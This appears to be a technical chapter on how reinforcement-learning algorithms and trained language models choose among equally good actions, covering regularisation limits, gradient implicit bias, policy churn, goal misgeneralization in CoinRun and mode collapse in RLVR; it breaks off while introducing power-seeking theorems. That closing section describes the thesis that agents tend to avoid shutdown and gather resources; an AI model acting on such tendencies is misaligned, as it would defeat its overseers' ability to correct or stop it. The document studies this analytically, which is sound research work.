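Random tie-breaking helped the agent that might have waited for ever, but it can harm an agent with several objectives. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and a utility function turns the list into a single score. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2024), in *Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three objectives. Utility is twice the first number minus the product of the other two. From state A the agent can go to B or C, where its next action ends the episode:

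| Route | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, first action | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| A to B, second action | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| A to C, first action | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| A to C, second action | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to B, where either action gives a utility of 9. But Q-learning stores the average reward list for each action, so if the agent chooses at random in B, its estimate for going there approaches (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore goes to C and gets a utility of 7. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference. It doesn't arise with a single reward, or with a utility function that is a weighted sum, because averaging tied actions then doesn't change their score.

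Whether tossing a coin in B is a mistake depends on what the user wants. If the user cares about each episode separately, they get 9 every time, and only the agent's estimate is wrong. If the user applies the utility function to average results over many episodes, the coin toss does reduce utility to 5.

Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with rules that always choose the first or last tied action. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Compared with the random rule, the first-action rule ended with the inferior policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total, and the last-action rule in 1,385 fewer. Since opposite rules helped almost equally, most of the improvement came from consistency rather than from happening to favour the right action in A.

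Consistent tie-breaking only partly solved the problem, and at some settings most or all trials still ended with the inferior policy. Exploration still mixes the two actions in B, and noise in the estimates can change which one looks better. The learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves the estimate, also matters. The agent prefers B only while its estimate lies within about 15% of either end of the line between the two reward lists. Intermediate learning rates tend to leave the estimate near the centre, and they produced the most failures.

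When the environment itself randomly produces one of the two reward lists, no tie-breaking rule can prevent the averaging. For users who care about each episode, Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of reward lists, so that the agent can apply the utility function to each possible result before averaging.

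## Which optimal policy a learning algorithm converges to

The tie-breaking rules described so far work on a table of values. Many learning algorithms instead adjust the probability of each action a little at a time, and when two actions tie, the policy drifts towards some split between them. For several standard algorithms, this split can be calculated exactly from the initial policy and how the algorithm measures the size of a step. When the objective doesn't determine the split, researchers call the tendency towards it an implicit bias. This bias is easiest to understand after a case where the objective does determine the split.

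### A penalty that leaves one best policy

Choose a fixed reference policy π_ref and charge the agent for departing from it. The usual charge in state s is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(s) = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)], summing over the actions a

It is zero when the two policies agree in s and positive otherwise. The regularised agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(s_t, a_t) − τ KL(s_t)], summing over the steps t

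where the temperature τ sets the price of departing. Entropy regularisation is a close relative. It adds τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. If the reference is uniform over k actions, the divergence is log k minus the entropy, so the two methods agree whenever every state has the same number of actions.

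For any positive τ, exactly one policy is best. Jhaveri and colleagues prove this using visit distributions that count actions as well as states. The expected return is linear in the visit distribution, and the penalty is strictly convex. If two different policies tied for the top score, a policy with a visit distribution halfway between theirs would have the average of their returns and a penalty below the average of theirs, so it would score higher than both.

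The best policy has the form

π_τ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_τ(s, a) / τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and Q_τ is like Q* except that it also counts future penalties. An action to which the reference gives probability zero keeps probability zero, however good it is. With a continuum of actions, this can exclude the optimum. Jhaveri and colleagues give the example of choosing a number between 0 and 1 when only ½ earns a reward of 1. A uniform reference picks ½ with probability zero, so the regularised value stays at 0 for every temperature.

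### What remains as the temperature falls

At a positive temperature τ, the agent gives up some reward to stay near the reference. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, showed for a wide class of algorithms that the values approach V* if the temperature falls to zero during learning. Müller and Cayci found that in finite discounted problems this loss of reward shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), up to a polynomial factor in 1/τ, where Δ is the gap between the best actions and the next best.

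Convergence of the values leaves open which optimal policy the agent approaches, but a short argument settles that too. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy and D(π) for its total discounted divergence from the reference. Since π_τ is best for the penalised objective, it scores at least as well as any ordinary optimal policy π*:

R(π_τ) − τ D(π_τ) ≥ R(π*) − τ D(π*)

But R(π*) is at least R(π_τ), so D(π_τ) is at most D(π*) for every optimal policy π*. The regularised policy's return is at most τ D(π*) below the optimum. As τ falls to 0, the regularised policy approaches the optimal policy with the least discounted divergence from the reference. Under entropy regularisation, it approaches the one with the greatest discounted entropy.

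This criterion adds up divergence or entropy over the whole future, so the split at one tie depends on the ties that lie ahead. The flower-bed grid shows the effect. Suppose the agent uses entropy regularisation and stands in the top-middle cell. If it moves right, it has only one optimal move at each later step, so there is no more entropy to collect. If it moves down, it reaches the centre, where two moves tie and a fair coin has entropy log 2. Going down with probability p therefore gives a discounted entropy of

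−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + γ p log 2

Setting the derivative to zero gives log [p / (1 − p)] = γ log 2, and so

p = 2^γ / (1 + 2^γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.65. The same holds by symmetry in the middle-left cell, so the agent crosses the flower bed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed a fair coin at every tie.

The limits of p match the two earlier ways of counting optimal behaviour from the start of the grid. As γ approaches 0, p approaches ½, the share of deterministic optimal policies that cross the flowers. As γ approaches 1, p approaches ⅔, the share of shortest paths that cross them, because maximising undiscounted entropy makes all six shortest paths equally likely.

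The pull towards the centre is one case of a more general effect of entropy regularisation. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied agents that must avoid failures such as falling off a cliff in *Viability of Future Actions*. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure for ever afterwards. A safe policy's entropy in a state cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of viable actions there, so entropy regularisation steers the agent away from states with few viable actions. In a grid with a fenced cliff, raising the temperature moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge and made the trip longer. In the garden, the same effect steers the agent towards the cell with the largest number of optimal ways forward, which happens to be the one with the flowers.

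A KL penalty with a reference that is uniform over the legal moves has no such effect in this grid. Two of the four legal moves from the centre are optimal, and so is one of the two from the top-right corner. Optimal behaviour therefore diverges from the reference by log 2 in either cell, and by equal amounts afterwards, so the limiting agent goes down from the top-middle cell with probability ½. The choice between an entropy bonus and this KL penalty can thus determine whether the agent favours the flowers.

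Temperature also blurs near ties. Bring back the penalty of 0.001 for stepping on the flowers. For an entropy-regularised agent at a low temperature, the log-odds of going down from the top-middle cell are very nearly

log [p / (1 − p)] = γ log 2 − 0.001/τ

At τ = 0.01 the penalty has little effect, and the agent still goes down 63% of the time. It goes down half the time at τ ≈ 0.0016, and less than once in 10,000 visits at τ = 0.0001.

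### Separating the two temperatures

In the top-middle cell, the regularised values of the two tied moves differ by γτ log 2, the value of the coin toss in the centre. This difference goes to zero as τ does. But the policy depends on the values divided by τ, so the log-odds between the two moves remain γ log 2.

Jhaveri and colleagues remove it with the temperature decoupling gambit. They compute the values at a lower temperature σ and then act on them at temperature τ. The log-odds become γ(σ/τ) log 2, which goes to 0 as σ/τ goes to 0. With τ = 0.01 and σ = τ², the agent goes down with probability 0.502. In the limit, it follows the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If the reference policy is uniform, the agent chooses among the tied actions with equal probability in every state, so it crosses the flower bed half of the time.

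For actions in A*(s), the two limits under a KL penalty are

ordinary: π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(−γ E[c(s′)])

decoupled: π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s)

where c(s′) is the least discounted divergence that an optimal policy can incur from the next state s′ onwards.

Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a problem with three states and two actions, using a uniform reference, γ = 0.9 and σ = τ². They estimated both policies with soft Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for regularised objectives. The results agreed in two states, but in the third the ordinary method collapsed onto one of two optimal actions, while the decoupled method took them equally often. In theory, the ordinary limit stops just short of a full collapse, because two actions allow at most log 2 of entropy per step. At this discount factor, future entropy can therefore add at most 9 log 2 to the log-odds, capping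 the odds at 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

Decoupling also makes the result less sensitive to rounding error. Jhaveri and colleagues returned to the choice between a sure return of 2 and a gamble with the same mean, and lowered the temperature for computing values to 10⁻⁹. With the ordinary method, the final return distribution differed between 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The decoupled method, which acted at the square root of that temperature, approached the even mixture in both. This is unsurprising because in 32-bit arithmetic the numbers just above 2 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so an error of one rounding step shifts the log-odds by about 240 at a temperature of 10⁻⁹ but by less than 0.01 at its square root.

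At any positive temperature, the decoupled policy is not optimal for the regularised objective. Jhaveri and colleagues also do not yet know how low the temperatures must be to bring the policy within a given distance of its limit.

### Gradient methods without a penalty

An agent can favour some optimal policies over others even when its objective contains no penalty. The simplest setting is a bandit, a problem with one state in which the agent picks an action a, or "arm", and receives reward r_a. Let r̄ be the mean reward under the current policy.

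The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, where ordinary gradient ascent measures it by how much it changes the underlying parameters. With infinitely small steps, the probabilities follow

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) (r_a − r̄)

and the solution is

π_t(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(t r_a)

The probabilities of two arms with the same reward change by the same factor, so their ratio stays at its initial value. The formula is also the regularised optimum described earlier, with the initial policy as the reference and a temperature of 1/t.

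Müller and Cayci prove that this match holds in every finite discounted problem if the gradients are exact, the steps are infinitely small, the policy has separate parameters for each state, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and the agent has some chance of visiting every state. At time t, the unpenalised natural gradient has reached exactly the policy that is best under a KL penalty with temperature 1/t. It therefore converges to the optimal policy with the least discounted divergence from its starting point. If it starts from a uniform policy and every state has the same number of actions, that is the optimal policy with the greatest discounted entropy, although its objective includes neither entropy nor divergence. On the grid, an agent that starts by choosing uniformly among legal moves ends up crossing the flower bed half the time.

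Real algorithms take finite steps, and their policies could keep changing among optimal policies even as the value converges. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, rule this out for the natural policy gradient with any constant step size η. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η Q_k(s, a)), where Q_k is the action's value under the current policy, and rescales. The log-ratio of two tied optimal actions therefore changes by η times the difference between their current values. Both values approach the same Q*, so the error in the value function limits that difference. The standard bound on the error shrinks like 1/k after k steps, which doesn't guarantee that the total change is finite, because the sum of 1/k is infinite. Li and Wei show that the error eventually shrinks exponentially. The total change in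 the log-ratio is then finite, so the policy converges to a limit in which tied optimal actions all have positive probability.

Li and Wei's proof covers a family of update rules, including projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the values to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. This rule reaches an optimal policy after finitely many steps and stays there. They contrast it with an earlier method that gradually reduces an explicit penalty. That method can also reach the optimal set in finitely many steps, but it may then keep moving within the set towards the optimal policy with the greatest entropy, without further gain in value.

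Plain gradient ascent treats ties differently. Give each arm a parameter θ_a and let π(a) be proportional to exp(θ_a), a form known as softmax. The gradient of the mean reward gives

dθ_a/dt = π(a) (r_a − r̄)

The extra factor π(a) means that an arm learns faster when the agent already picks it often. For two arms a and b that tie at the best reward r*,

d/dt log [π(a) / π(b)] = [π(a) − π(b)] (r* − r̄)

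So the arm that starts ahead pulls further ahead for as long as the agent still takes worse arms.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) handles several optimal actions by tracking the sum of their probabilities, which does not determine how that total is divided among them. In a bandit with exact gradients, suppose a is the most probable optimal arm and b is another optimal arm. Dividing one parameter's rate of change by the other's shows that exp(−θ_b) − exp(−θ_a) stays constant. The sum of all the parameters is also constant, so the worse arms can lose all their probability only if θ_a grows without limit. Then exp(−θ_a) goes to 0 and exp(−θ_b) approaches a positive constant, so θ_b approaches a finite limit and a ends up with all the probability.

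Take two equally good arms with initial probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a worse arm with 50%. By the time plain gradient ascent has reduced the worse arm to 1%, the good arms stand at 82% and 17%. Three update rules lead from this start to three different optimal policies:

| Update rule | What stays fixed between tied arms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | the ratio of their probabilities | 60%, 40%, 0% |
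| Projected Q-ascent | the difference between their probabilities | 55%, 45%, 0% |
| Plain softmax gradient | exp(−θ_b) − exp(−θ_a) | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same law for the final outcomes of whole episodes. They conclude that maximising expected return makes collapse inevitable, but their theorem supports a narrower claim. If every outcome ties, each reward equals the mean and the probabilities don't change. Tied outcomes that start with exactly equal probabilities also stay equal, at least until noise separates them. Sinha and colleagues write that the law holds even with KL regularisation, but a penalty changes the objective and so changes the law. Their abstract also describes a different rule, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. The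 natural gradient follows that rule, which would leave tied outcomes at their initial ratio.

They also tested a remedy, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, put most of its probability on one region. The corrected version covered all four, and the distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The remedy also affects outcomes that aren't tied, because it makes each outcome's target probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the target probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, which give a mean reward of 0.9 instead of the maximum of 1.

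### Actor-critic

The results for gradient methods assume that the agent knows the exact values of its current policy. In actor-critic methods, a "critic" has to estimate these values from experience, and an "actor" uses the estimates to adjust the policy.

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, analyse an actor-critic algorithm that has no exploration bonus or regularisation and learns from one unbroken stream of experience. The actor starts from a uniform policy and updates it by adding a multiple of the estimated values to the scores that determine its action probabilities. Hu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. They also assume that expected rewards and expected next states are linear functions of the features that describe the state and action. Because the agent is never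 reset, some optimal policy must also be able to get from any state to any other.

With suitable step sizes, they prove that with high probability every policy along the way stays within a fixed divergence of the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. The limit on the divergence is

log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions. It doesn't grow with the length of training, so the agent cannot gradually abandon any optimal action altogether in the states that count. This also keeps the agent exploring, which is what lets the critic's estimates stay accurate.

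The bound is very loose and does not show that the agent converges to the uniform policy. For γ = 0.9 and four actions, it is about 101. If two actions tied in every state, a policy could take one of them with probability below 10⁻⁸⁸ everywhere and still satisfy the bound.

Hu and colleagues use "maximum-entropy optimal policy" for the policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state, which is the decoupled limit for a uniform reference. Müller and Cayci's "generalized" maximum-entropy optimal policy instead minimises divergence over the whole future. In the grid with an entropy bonus, the first policy has a 50% chance of crossing the flowers and the second has a 65% chance.

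### Equally good answers from a language model

Developers often train language models with a reward and a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. For a single prompt this is a bandit in which each complete answer y is an arm. The strength of the penalty usually goes by the letter β. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so

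R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

must be the same for every answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the resulting formula:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose the earlier model gives one correct answer with probability 0.09 and a different correct answer with probability 0.01. Both earn a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. The exponential factor is the same for the two correct answers, so it cancels from their ratio:

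| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.04% |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The ratio is 9 to 1 at every β. Reward raises the total share of the correct answers, and the earlier model determines how that share is split among them.

This depends on applying the penalty to whole answers, or equivalently summing it over tokens without discounting. Suppose the earlier model starts with token A or token B with equal probability, and goes on to a correct answer 18% of the time after A and 2% of the time after B. That gives the probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 above. Either first token can lead to a correct answer, so the two tie in optimal value. With a decoupled limit taken token by token, the policy would choose A and B equally often and always finish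 correctly, so the two correct answers would be equally common.

The formula describes an exact optimum that a model may be unable to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can then favour collapse. When β is small, even a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large difference in divergence, and a model can easily learn to repeat a single correct answer. Suppose a model can keep the 9-to-1 mixture only by being wrong 1% of the time, but is always right if it gives just one answer. Its divergence from the earlier model is about 2.22 with the mixture, 2.41 if it always gives the common answer and 4.61 if it always gives the rare one. For β below about 0.055, always giving the common answer scores better than the mixture. Below about 0.004, always giving the rare answer also scores better than the mixture. A larger β preserves the mixture but can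 reduce accuracy, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that the size of this reduction varies greatly between tasks.

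## What training adds in large neural networks

The exact results for gradient methods assume that a policy has separate parameters for each state. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update meant for one state also changes its output in others. The theorems therefore don't apply, and researchers have to find out by experiment which of several equally good behaviours training produces.

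Which of several tied optimal actions a trained network chooses could depend on the initial weights, the architecture, the solution that exploration finds first, the order of the training data, or noise in the samples. An ordinary training run mixes these factors, so separating them takes experiments that change one and hold the rest fixed.

### Policy churn

A value-based deep learning agent trains a network to estimate Q-values and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changes that action. Across 15 Atari games, it changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a standard agent, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. At 10% per update, a typical run of ten million updates changes the greedy action an average of a million times in each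 state. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

The greedy action can change without affecting the score. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, it still changed in about 5% of states per update.

Some Atari games ignore certain buttons, so several actions do exactly the same thing, but most of the changes were not between these equivalent actions. Even when Schaul and colleagues listed every action three times, switches between copies were not especially common. The copies tie exactly in Q*, but the network had apparently not learned that they were equivalent. Near ties explain more of the churn. Advantage Learning, which artificially widens the gaps between actions by lowering the values of worse ones, reduced the churn substantially.

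Exact ties mattered more in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The game is small enough for researchers to compute Q* exactly, and the best actions tie in most states because the paddle has time to make up for a wrong move while the ball is still high. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, its greedy action kept changing in the tied states, but it changed less and less often in states where the move mattered.

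To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one factor at a time. Churn persisted when they fixed the source of the data, and when they replaced the network's shifting value targets with returns from actual play. It dropped sharply only when they froze part of the network, leaving the rest as a linear function of fixed features. This identifies the architecture as a cause, although they think churn also needs noisy updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) later described a feedback loop in which unintended changes to the value estimates alter the policy, which then affects the value estimates.

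Churn also affects which solutions an agent finds. DoubleDQN learned well in many games without any random moves, because its changing greedy policy already gave it varied experience. When it still made no random moves but chose actions using a copy of the network refreshed only every 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games.

The order of the data can settle a tie even without a network, as Schaul and colleagues point out with a two-armed bandit. Suppose that "right" and "down" are both worth 1, that their estimates start at 0 and 0.01, and that each update moves one estimate a tenth of the way to 1. If the updates alternate, starting with "right", the first puts "right" ahead by 0.1 to 0.01, the second puts "down" ahead by 0.109 to 0.1, and the lead keeps changing with every update. If "down" goes first, it stays ahead throughout. Isolating this effect in a large network would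 require runs with the same initial weights and the same examples in different orders. Repeating a run with a new random seed is not enough, since the seed usually changes the initial weights and the exploratory moves as well.

### Two goals that fit the same training data

Whole policies can also tie because they differ only in situations that never come up in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a tie in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy of going to the coin and a policy of going right earned the same reward. When the coin was placed randomly in tests, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

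An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues compared how often the trained agent got the coin with how often an agent would touch an invisible one. The trained agent got the coin slightly more often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so the difference may come from better dodging of monsters and lava.

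Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that always goes right then misses some coins during training, so the two policies no longer tie. The new levels do not have to cover every coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

A habit can also survive a small difference in reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, and in tests it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. Although the corner was no longer always the right place to go, these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

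Another maze from Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both features had predicted the reward perfectly in training, so the reward cannot explain the preference for colour. The researchers report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across random seeds, which suggests a cause shared by the runs, possibly the architecture, the learning algorithm or the images. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

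In all these tests, the agent's options were no longer tied when it had to choose. If the coin earns the reward, running past it is worse than collecting it. The CoinRun results are therefore evidence about how trained behaviour generalises to unseen situations, and only indirectly about how an agent picks among equally good actions.

### Equally correct answers

Exact ties are common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program checks each answer and typically gives all correct ones the same reward.

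Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, used a small model to separate sampling noise from initialisation. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and they trained it with GRPO five times from each of three starting points:

| Initial ratio among correct outputs | Output that came to dominate |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | the first in 3 runs, the second in 1, the third in 1 |
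| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the first in all 5 runs |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the first in all 5 runs |

When the correct outputs start equal, only sampling noise can separate them. One happens to appear more often in a batch, and the update makes it more likely. Once an output is ahead, its lead tends to grow, as under plain gradient ascent, and even the mild advantage in the second row decided every run. Five runs per row is a small sample, and a list of 20 scores has almost no architecture, but this is a clean test with exact ties.

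Real language models narrow in a similar way. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* introduces ModeBench, a set of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning a snack from a list of ingredients. A program identifies which solution each correct answer gives. If q_c is the share of correct answers that give solution c, the diversity score is

1 − Σ q_c², summing over the solutions c

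One measure of variety in a model's solutions is the chance that two of its correct answers to the same problem differ. This chance is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and ½ if it divides its answers evenly between two. Training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, lowered the chance in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three algorithms and five kinds of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, the number fell to as few as 22.

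A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made eight attempts to colour each of 128 graphs. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the model gave only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. The test used the finished model, so it does not show which stage of training caused it to repeat the same colourings.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which a model loses its alternatives. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a solver can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The share also fell, from 56% to 29%, on the 58 problems it could solve at both points, so the decline was not just due to problems it had stopped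 solving.

Most of the loss came at the start of the answer. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the trained model completed a solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8%. They also found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the model at step 275 could still complete it 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50.

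Completed solutions to a Countdown puzzle tie, but their openings tie only for a model that is equally likely to complete each one. Suppose a half-trained model succeeds 30% of the time after "4 ×" and 10% of the time after "9 −". Training will favour "4 ×" because it is the better opening for that model, even though a perfect player would succeed with either. A temporary difference in skill can therefore decide between options that tie in Q*.

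Pretraining also affects which answers remain after reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) tests this by pretraining small models on different mixtures of two mathematics datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which have different answer formats. With one mixture, reinforcement learning quickly moved the model to the TinyGSM format, although it was rarer at the start. When the pretraining data contained twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, the model settled on that format instead. The formats differed in accuracy, so this was not a tie, and the paper counts the second outcome as a failure. If pretraining can outweigh a difference in reward, it could plausibly also determine the choice when rewards are equal.

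An algorithm also cannot reinforce an option that it never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that should learn to switch to a new action after their own failures. The model learned the new action, and applied it more widely, only when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action was above a threshold. Otherwise it kept its old habit. Switching was the better choice, so the experiment isolates exploration but does not involve a tie.

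A model may appear to favour one style of reasoning because its training set has more problems for which that style is the best choice, without any tie-breaking. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on two types of problem in proportions of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10. The share of "forward" reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it.

### Remedies and exceptions

Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over the correct answers. They tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, measuring how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of 64 attempts does:

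| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, with penalty | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

An ordinary entropy bonus was less reliable. In the 20-output model, it preserved variety among the correct outputs but also raised the probability of the wrong ones, because it rewards spreading probability over all outputs, correct or not.

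The ModeBench researchers instead store one example of each correct solution that the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. On Qwen2.5-3B, this replay raised the diversity score by 0.134 with one algorithm and 0.088 with another, and accuracy also improved. Replay cannot restore a solution that the model never found. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, diversity on the snack-planning problems was also slightly lower with replay (0.348) than without it (0.384).

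A KL penalty preserves the variety of the original model, so it works best when that model already gives varied answers. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty did better than replay on the Python and snack-planning problems. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends reversing the direction of the penalty, which makes the model keep rehearsing its original answers. The usual version does little to stop the model from dropping some of them.

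A remedy for lost diversity can improve one measure of diversity and worsen another. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that GRPO reduced the variety of equations in correct answers on all six benchmarks tested. On one of them, GSM8K, a rival method labelled "Unlikely" raised the score for varied equations from 0.382 to 0.412 but lowered the score for varied wording from 0.291 to 0.244.

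Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers much. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer to mathematics problems. It fell from 1.06 to 0.74 when a Qwen model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, which went through two other kinds of fine-tuning first, it fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 during reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why their entropy fell by different amounts. Even in the Countdown run, coverage rose from 10% to 34% in the first 50 steps, as the model learned to give its answers in a valid format.

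Zhou and Li also trained a model to imitate lists of Countdown solutions. It found 47% of all solutions when trained on one example per problem and 77% when trained on eight. The imitation objective rewards a model for giving probability to every solution shown, so it does not treat all correct answers as interchangeable.

A model can learn something new even as its range of answers narrows. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that solves a problem even once in a few attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in many. More training on that problem cannot improve the many-attempt score by much, but it still concentrates the model on its favoured solutions. This narrowing can lower the overall score and hide real gains on other problems.

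### Choosing from a list

Another way to study ties is to give a trained model a list of options and change only their order or labels. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presents pairs of options in both orders. A model that responded only to content would prefer the same option each time. The effect of position was concentrated in near ties, where the two options had similar utility for the model, which is what a small fixed bonus for one position would produce. A bonus of 0.1 can change the choice between options worth 1 and 1.05, but not between options worth 1 and 2.

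Multiple-choice exams are harder to interpret because each question has one correct answer, so being unsure between two options is different from rating them as equally good. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that the order of the options matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three answers.

A better example of an exact tie comes from *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), in which models wrote the exam questions themselves. A question is equally good whichever letter has the correct answer, but the models clearly favoured some letters. Llama models favoured A in two of the three tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and Gemini models used B and C more often. Almost all the models underused D. Removing the letters made the models put the correct answer first more often, so the labels had an effect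 separate from position. The experiment does not show which stage of training produced these biases.

Order and label effects are sometimes very small. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, and listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. In 83% of cases, a model gave the same answer to an item in all 33 draws. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points on yes/no questions. We would expect small average effects if most items are not close to a tie.

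An average can also hide large effects on individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotates the options on a test of social bias while keeping the model and questions fixed. Using a single arrangement changed the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between answering and declining because of option position.

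Position can also affect the reward. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds position bias in strong reward models too. Two answers that a person would consider equal may therefore receive different scores. If they do, they are not tied under the reward used in training, and the policy learns to prefer the one with the higher score.

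## Why power-seeking theorems range over many reward functions

A gardener who wrote the reward function knows the agent's goal but may not know which path it will take. Someone who worries about future AI systems may know neither. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that we can still predict something about such systems. Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping options open help with almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to do them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and in 2021 Turner and colleagues turned part of it into theorems about MDPs.

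The theorems describe what is optimal for most reward functions. They don't show which action an agent takes when several are optimal for the same reward function, though a phrase like "most optimal policies avoid shutdown" can make the two questions easy to confuse.

### Unknown rewards and unsettled ties

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, such as an observer's beliefs about an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of action a in state s as

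P_D(s, a, γ) = the probability that, for a reward function R drawn from D, some optimal policy takes a in s

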